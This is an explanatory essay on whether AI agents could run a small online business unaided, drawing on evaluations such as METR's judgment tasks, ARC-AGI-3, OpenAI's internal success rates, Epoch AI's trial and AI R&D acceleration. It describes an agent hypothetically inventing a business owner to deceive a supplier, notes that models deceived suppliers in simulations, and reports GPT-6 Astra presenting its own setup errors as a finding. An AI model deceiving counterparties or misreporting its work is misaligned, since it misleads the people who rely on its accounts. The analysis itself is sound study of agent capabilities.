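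A count of useful designs is a poor measure of progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that people who reject all of a model's research ideas may see no progress even if each generation gets closer to the standard. Suppose each new model writes 20 designs whose quality is normally distributed, and a useful design has to be four standard deviations better than the first model's average. If every generation raises the average by one standard deviation, the expected number of useful designs from the first five models is about 0.0006, 0.03, 0.5, 3 and 10. The staff would probably find nothing useful from the first three models, even though average quality rose by the same amount with every generation.

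So a run of zeros also can't show that a limitation is deep. METR's two verbal ratings are better evidence of improvement than the count, but they can't show how fast the improvement is. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset by Cooper and colleagues, since METR (2026) had included it among five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. The dataset covers questions that have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can still judge the arguments. For instance, supporters and critics of utilitarianism can agree that an objection about infinite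 amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for a finite world.

The dataset pairs a short text defending a position with critiques of it. Experts rate each critique on how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target, whether its claims are correct, and several other qualities, then give it an overall rating from 0 to 1. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. A model rates the same critiques, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique 0.2 too high would not lower a model's score, because correlation measures only whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Experts disagree with one another, so the best achievable score is about 85.

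In one item, Claude Opus 4 overrated a critique of an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the premise describes a belief, but it then treated the argument as a familiar fallacy. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since anyone who accepts that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true accepts her moral beliefs too. A critique that explained this got overall ratings of 0.95 to 1.

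Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Worked examples led the model to reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures, so part of the weakness came from how people had prompted it. An agent that checked its own plans with so little thought might approve a bad plan because it resembled a good one.

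LMCA also has weaknesses. In the first version, one researcher rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the human standard was largely her judgment. The researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, while a disproportionate share of the model-written ones were weak. A model could therefore score fairly well by recognising the style. However, the researchers deliberately added model-written critiques that the best AI judges disagreed about, which made the dataset harder for models.

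In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper and colleagues have since combined three benchmarks into one index. They hope that AI systems will help people plan for the risks of AI, and much of that planning involves questions that no experiment can settle in time.

Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said that much more work was needed for a fuller understanding. That seems fair, given that there were two tasks, both graded by small groups of experts. But other evidence also suggests a gap. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found agents weak at strategic judgment, based partly on eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. By contrast, agents succeeded on some tasks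 in the MirrorCode benchmark that would take people weeks. There, an agent always has an exact target, because it has to recreate an existing complex program, though without seeing its code.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games, tests how agents handle unfamiliar situations. The agent gets no instructions and has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The benchmark came out in March 2026 with 135 games, some public and others wholly or partly private, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game.

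R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, did no better. The table combines the launch result with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
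| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 100% |

The score depends on whether a player finishes the levels and on how many actions it needs compared with people. The comparison has become more lenient since the launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard used to be the second-best person on each level, which made the result depend too much on luck. It is now the median person who completed the level. If five people completed a level in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 actions, the standard would rise from 12 to 20. The change makes early and late scores hard to compare exactly, but it explains little of GPT-6 Astra's success. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model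 beat the median on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games.

Memory made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. It scored at most 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which carried forward only the notes the model saved. Some apparent failures of judgment may therefore occur because the agent has lost its earlier reasoning, a problem better scaffolds can fix.

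GPT-6 Astra also showed some of the general habits that reinforcement learning might teach. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, extended it when guards and patrols appeared, and built a tool to compare its predictions with what happened, much as a person might check their assumptions in an unfamiliar job.

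These results are strong evidence that present methods can cope with unfamiliar rules. They should be read with some caution because developers may have trained their models on the public games or similar ones, although ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra's main scores on unpublished games. The leading agents' quick progress in Li and colleagues' text games, which also had unfamiliar rules, supports the same conclusion.

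The success was also expensive, and it may not extend to the models that an independent agent could run. The 99.9% result cost almost $19,000, or at least $139 a game even if the test had included all 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players less than $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a company known for publishing its models' weights, scored only 5.81%. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for some of the company's other models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so this result is weak evidence of how far open models lag.

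ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. An agent that repeats a move in the same position gets the same result, but a payment company may respond differently to a repeated request because it has a record of the first.

### Proofs and a simulated network

AI systems have also solved problems that no person had. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026), the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in the field. In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional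 spaces (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026). Both results passed computer proof checkers.

AI agents made a similar advance in security. The UK AI Security Institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026) that the two models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had not planted a way in, but it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

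These results are hard to explain if models can only repeat solutions from their training data, because no training set contained a disproof that nobody had found. A more careful sceptic can still point out that each problem came with an exact test of success. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and an attempt to break into a computer works or fails.

An exact test makes up for a lot of poor judgment. If a model tries 1,000 different approaches to a theorem and each has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, or about 99.3%. A checker then picks out the correct proof, so the model can succeed by persistence. Without a checker, it would need good judgment to identify the five or so correct answers among the 1,000.

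This reply can be taken too far. The checker usually assesses only a finished argument, and to produce a long one the model has to pick a promising approach, find useful intermediate results, and choose when to abandon an idea. There are far too many possible proofs for blind search to work, so the models must have some ability to recognise a promising line of thought. How much of this ability they must have depends on how many approaches they tried and abandoned before they succeeded.

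The autumn's results refute the claim that agents fail whenever a problem is new, and they show a kind of judgment that matters in research. It is still unclear how well agents choose when no exact test exists, though METR's judgment tasks suggest that they are weaker there. METR's ratings changed within a year, which makes an engineering gap more likely than a deep limitation, but only slightly, because the change comes from a single kind of task.

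### Closed accounts and suspicious suppliers

An agent on its own would face both kinds of problem, often in the same incident. The table gives examples from the recipe site, including a supplier that sells the site nutrition data.

| Obstacle | Quick feedback | Slow or missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The host closes the site's account | Whether the site works on another host | Whether the new host will close the account too |
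| The payment company asks for proof of identity | Whether it has received the agent's reply | How a reviewer will decide, and what a refusal will affect later |
| The data supplier becomes suspicious | Whether it delivers the next file | Whether it trusts the agent, and whom it has told |
| Subscriptions fall | How many customers left this week | Why they left, and whether a new feature would bring them back |

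The parts that give quick feedback resemble the games in ARC-AGI-3. An unfamiliar sign-up page responds to each entry, so an agent as good at new games as GPT-6 Astra has a reasonable chance of working out what the page requires, if it reads the screen correctly. But failed attempts have worse consequences than in a game. The agent can't experiment freely, because a company that has rejected two applications may examine the third more closely.

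Quick feedback can also mislead. Suppose the supplier asks to speak to the site's owner. The agent could admit that there is no owner, offer to pay in advance, or invent an owner. If the lie satisfies the supplier, next week's file will arrive on time, and the agent may conclude that lying was the right choice. Months later the supplier finds out, ends the contract and warns the hosting company. An agent that learned only from the quick result would repeat the lie with other suppliers. This concern has some support, since the leading models deceived suppliers in Andon Labs' simulations.

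An agent can turn some slow problems into quicker ones. It can show a new price to a tenth of its customers, ask a departing subscriber why they left, or buy one month of data before signing a yearly contract. Training on verifiable tasks could teach habits like these. The agent would still have to recognise that it doesn't know the answer, which agents often fail to do when there is no error message.

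The agent can also limit the damage from a bad decision. Suppose it makes one difficult decision a month, gets 70% of them right, and a tenth of its mistakes are fatal. Its chance of surviving the year is $0.97^{12}$, or about 69%. Halving its mistakes would raise that to 83%. If it made as many mistakes as before but only one in fifty was fatal, for instance because it kept a second host and some savings, its chance would rise to 93%.

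So mediocre judgment might be enough for a business as simple as the recipe site, if the agent can recover from its mistakes. But some decisions don't allow for a mistake. For example, a second host won't help if the payment company holds all of the site's money and gives the agent one chance to explain who owns the account.

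## Whether test results carry over to real work

In METR's latest results, the best agents have a 50% time horizon of about a working week. METR rejects the interpretation that an agent could therefore do an employee's job for a week and succeed half the time. In late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI published evidence on how well agents handle the work of those organizations' own staff.

### How test tasks differ from jobs

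Suppose the recipe site still misreads "tbsp" in some recipes. If the repair were a test task, the agent would get a folder of code, a few examples and a clear instruction, and a program would check the result on 200 recipes the agent had never seen. On the real site, a customer emails the agent "shopping list wrong again". The agent has to work out which recipe the customer means, why last month's repair didn't fix the problem and whether a new one would break something else, and it has to judge for itself when it has finished.

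METR's original paper lists five ways its tasks differ from hard real ones. Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*, a critique published in Transformer. A program can score every METR task. No task involves other agents, whether colleagues or competitors. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

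METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task that takes a person at least a minute. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. On the messier half, no model in the paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. The paper is from March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to current agents. Messier tasks may also be longer, which would lower success anyway. But Witkin is right that readers can't tell from the famous chart how much messiness affects success.

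Automatic scoring can overstate agents' abilities even on real programming tasks. In 2025 follow-up work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of only by automatic tests. A test can confirm that the recipe converter now gives the right quantities, but someone deciding whether to accept the code would also want to know whether the next programmer could understand it and whether it fits the rest of the project. Code that passes the tests may therefore be a good draft that still needs work.

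People at work also know the history of what they are working on, and METR's contractors were slower because they didn't. Witkin points to a small comparison in METR's paper that suggests how much slower they were. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

If that ratio held for the whole suite, GPT-5's 137-minute horizon would shrink to between 8 and 27 minutes of an insider's time. The true correction is probably smaller, because METR designed the tasks to need little background knowledge, but it is unlikely to be negligible. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that contractors spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent a substantial part of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

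Witkin makes two further criticisms. First, METR paid its contractors by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most contractors had a reason to work slowly. Second, models may have seen some of the answers in training, because many of the tasks are public. Of the 35 families of longer tasks Witkin could identify, 11 had published solutions and another 10 had published instructions.

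Witkin concludes that "the METR graph cannot be saved". One reader replied that the chart clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict exactly where it will fail to generalise. Making such predictions seems better than rejecting the chart, since errors in the human times barely affect the doubling time if they are similar for all tasks. Witkin's best answer is that experts might cut the times for long tasks much more than for short ones, which would make the true growth slower than the chart shows. Settling that would require new timings of such experts doing the tasks.

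### Success on employees' own requests

A company whose staff use agents all day can study the outcomes of real requests instead of artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, describes using an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, judge whether each request succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out requests whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful requests estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

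In November, OpenAI published new figures with an updated method, in a post also called *Research acceleration* (2026). This time it estimated how often agents finished a request without human intervention. The rates in the top half of the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on requests worth 2–4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
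| Success on requests worth 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon implied by these rates | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon implied by these rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons in the bottom half come from drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates, placing each range of task lengths at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). In October, the odds of success fell from 0.85 to 0.54 when task length doubled. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives odds of 1 (50% success) at about 2.2 hours and odds of 4 (80% success) at about 16 minutes.

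The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range they cover. If the October rate for the shorter requests had been 49% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 31 minutes, nearly twice as long. The 50% horizon would have risen only to about 2 hours 40 minutes, so it is the more reliable of the two figures. It doubled in about five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's November results and seven months in METR's original estimate.

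OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they hand over to agents, so the rise in success rates doesn't measure the models alone. The rates overstate the improvement if researchers have learned which requests agents are good at, and understate it if they now delegate work they used to keep for themselves.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That is probably too harsh, since some of the other requests will have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers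 OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

### Naam's comparison

Naam compared company data like these with forecasts based on benchmarks. For models that METR had not measured, he used METR-style horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecasts were even further off, at 111 and 114 times the companies' horizons.

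He also estimated the 80% horizon of the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the October success rates. For Google, Naam links to the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates October 13, 2026.

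The internal horizons summarise what agents did with real requests, although they rely partly on an estimate of human time. The benchmark side of Naam's ratio is an extrapolation, and the 26.7-hour figure looks too high. It exceeds the 16-hour limit of METR's main suite, where only 31 of 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By that rule, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of roughly three or four working weeks.

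METR's reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is one working week. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GPT-6 Astra joint first on the ECI in late October, so no model available in September should have had a much higher score. A working week at 50% suggests about 7 to 10 hours at 80%, or 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR's measurement therefore supports Naam's ratio of 33 much better than his ratio of 133.

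The choice of 80% success also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's rates imply a length of 2.2 hours at 50% success, and a working week is about 18 times that. Success rates seem to fall more gradually with length on real requests than on METR's tasks, perhaps because many short requests fail for reasons unrelated to length.

In a reply to critics, Naam addresses the objection that some requests may be impossible from the start. A researcher might ask for results from a file that no longer exists, or change their mind halfway. If one request in five were like that, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. Even one in ten would cut the 80% horizon of an agent with GPT-5's curve by more than half, but its 50% horizon by only about a quarter. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, so this affects its horizons much less.

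The definition of success differs too. METR's agents pass or fail an automatic test, and nobody interrupts them. OpenAI's November rates exclude any request in which a person intervened, even if the researcher stepped in only to save time and the agent would have succeeded alone. If interventions were still as common in October as in the September post, counting assisted successes would at least double the 35% rate for four-to-eight-hour requests. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two posts.

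The two sides may also be counting different people's time. METR uses the time of skilled outsiders. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take, and for a request from inside the company, that estimate may well reflect an insider's time. If insiders were five times faster than outsiders, the 18-fold gap at 50% would shrink to less than fourfold. The gap would disappear if they were 18 times faster, but so large a difference is hard to believe for tasks that METR designed to need little background.

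Naam's claim that the gap is growing is better supported than his largest ratios. Between March and October, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.9-fold. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's rates grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened by about half. For the 80% horizon, the gap widened about threefold, but that result relies on the figure that a change of three percentage points can double. Naam compares June with October, and four months is a short time to establish a trend when the mix of requests is also changing.

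METR had conceded much of this before Naam wrote. It explained that an eight-hour horizon on the chart doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A gap of 18 or 33 times fits within that range. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it. His criticism applies more strongly to people who read the chart as a forecast of when agents will replace employees.

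The benchmark results could still be accurate. An agent could write the tightly specified C compiler that Cotra mentions and still fail at a half-hour task because the researcher who requested it left out something everyone on the team knows. Naam can say little about Anthropic, one of the leading companies, because it has not released comparable data.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

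Epoch AI avoided having to estimate how long tasks take people by asking only whether the work was good enough. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. The models had to meet the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch AI could hand it over to the model.

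Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the required items on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Fable 5.1 produced a chart with far too much on it, even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphics.

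The most serious mistake came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

The result was the same for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a November round met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

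An average of 65% doesn't show how close agents are to doing these jobs. They may have far to go if the items they miss are the hard ones, but they may also be close. If a task has ten items and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 93% per item, it will meet all ten about half the time. A model could therefore improve a great deal while passing almost no tasks, then begin to pass many within a short period.

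Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff have now partly automated that step. The trial therefore leaves out work that agents can already do. If a trial drops each task once models master it, its results will keep showing that models can't do the job, even as the share of the job left to people shrinks. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are also a narrow sample.

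### What an agent with no employer could ignore

Nobody would check the recipe agent's work against a house style. A cluttered chart on the site might put off a few visitors, but the web host would still accept the agent's payment. Such flaws of style and presentation account for much of the gap that Epoch AI measured, and for some of the gap between code that passes tests and code that a colleague would accept.

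Code quality would matter more over time because the agent would have to maintain everything it wrote. If it patches the converter in a hurry every time a customer complains, by autumn it may have a program that it can't change safely.

The agent also wouldn't be handicapped by not knowing an employer's unwritten habits because, unlike a contractor working on METR's code, it would have been there for every decision about the site. Whether this helped the agent would depend on what it had recorded in its notes.

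OpenAI's figures on unaided work are more relevant, because nobody would step in to help an agent running the recipe site. But a researcher's intervention counts against self-sustaining autonomy only if it rescues the agent, for example by pointing out that it has been editing the wrong file for an hour. If the researcher tells the agent to try a different idea, the agent has failed to do what the researcher wanted, and an agent running its own business has no researcher to please.

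The rates by type of work support different conclusions. Agents already monitor training runs for problems without help about four times in five, and that work is much like monitoring a website. Their rate is only 25% for inference and serving code, the kind of work needed to keep their own model running. That work may be easier for them than for OpenAI's engineers, who serve models to an enormous number of users. An agent with an open-weight model could install existing software, as the agents in Palisade's copying experiments did.

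The kinds of messiness that METR left out would be harder to avoid. The recipe agent would deal constantly with other parties, on a small budget, in a setting that changes even when it does nothing. It could lose an account over one mistaken refund or missed bill. Choosing a simple business could reduce its exposure, but even a simple business would have suppliers, bills and rivals.

Misreading an experiment, as GPT-6 Astra did, would be the most dangerous failure in such a business. Suppose the agent limits how much text the site can process, and 22% of customers' recipes come back empty as a result. If the agent concludes that those customers take poor photographs, it may spend a week writing advice on lighting while the subscriptions that pay for its server run out.

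## Whether automated AI research would close the gaps quickly

Forecasters with short timelines can accept that agents still misread experiments and misjudge people. They expect AI to do much of the research needed to fix these weaknesses, faster than people would. If they are right, it matters less whether a weakness needs more engineering or a new method, because automated researchers could supply either.

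### The argument and its critics

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments.
2. Research speeds up substantially as a result.
3. Faster research produces better AI researchers, so the speed-up lasts or grows.
4. The improvements extend to the skills agents lack, which arrive in months instead of years, even if some need new methods.

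METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automation produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate. It adds that researchers still disagree significantly.

People who doubt agents' research judgment don't accept that AI can do most of the work of AI research. OpenAI's records give them some support, since its agents seem to finish only about half of the requests that would take a person two hours. Others accept that AI can write the code but expect research to speed up much less, because every experiment still needs computing power. Another group expects any speed-up to fade as good ideas get harder to find. Naam's complaint about benchmarks applies to the last step, since automated research could improve agents' test scores enormously but their performance in real jobs much less.

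The argument doesn't require a company to automate all of its research. METR (2026) made this point in May when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before full automation.

### When only part of the work speeds up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do half of the work ten times as fast. That half now takes five days, but the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days and the overall speed-up is only about 1.8. In general, if AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

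$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $f = 0.8$ and $s = 10$, the project takes 28 days and the speed-up is about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 2 when $f = 0.5$ and 5 when $f = 0.8$. Raising AI's share of the work from half to four-fifths therefore helps far more than making AI faster at the half it already does.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on AI's role in the company's research, describes an example. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the new bottleneck.

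The formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. In practice they can do more of the work that AI has sped up, for example by testing ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. That can raise the overall speed-up above the formula's figure, although the tenth test usually adds less information than the first.

### More code

Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Neither number can be used directly in the formula, because the 80% is a share of code, while $f$ is a share of working time, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

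Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. He assumed researchers spent half their time on code before they had AI. If they had kept the same mix of work, their code output could at most have doubled, however fast AI wrote it. An eightfold increase means they changed how they work, much of the new code is worth less than the old, or both.

Kwa used a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another. If code output rises by a factor $M$ and coding used to take a share $\beta$ of the time, a researcher's total output rises by

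$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, and to about 2 if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 excludes any help AI gives with work other than coding. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

One reason for doubt is the quality of AI-written code. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Those results date from March 2026, but by the time of the June report, many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was about as good as a person's.

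Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same and each researcher produces 2.5 times as much, research goes $2.5^{0.55} \approx 1.7$ times as fast. On these assumptions, eight times as much code corresponded to less than twice the speed of research in mid-2026.

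Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR has good reason to distrust such estimates. In its early-2025 trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Their tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still be poor at judging their own speed.

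### Faster experiments

METR tried to repeat that trial in late 2025. METR (2026) found that programmers were withholding tasks from the study because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A trial that leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most will underestimate AI's effect.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoids this problem by giving all participants AI and the same task. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

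This is better evidence than a survey, but it covers only one automatically scored task. It also compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. If half of all research were like this task and the rest stayed the same, switching to Fable 5 would make research as a whole about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic runs a similar test on every new model, which works without a human partner. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was and does not carry over to real training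 runs.

Claude has also run a more open-ended project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, which was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is a serious drawback if companies hope to develop new methods through small, cheap experiments.

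Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These models might already have helped researchers notice mistakes, but they would have been poor replacements for researchers who were doing well.

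Faster experiments also don't guarantee more discoveries. A reader of Kwa's note commented that AI had let people test product ideas more quickly and cheaply, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

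The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam used in his comparison. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

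METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

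The data might show a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Anthropic introduced Mythos in 2026 as a new family of models above Opus, and a larger model can raise scores once without speeding up later progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this could explain the public models' scores taken alone but argues that scores from unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump combined with progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. If so, the acceleration would be real but smaller than METR's main estimate.

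Hiring may have contributed too. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

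Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. This is the hardest problem for outsiders, who can read METR's overall conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict had reviewed that person's contributions.

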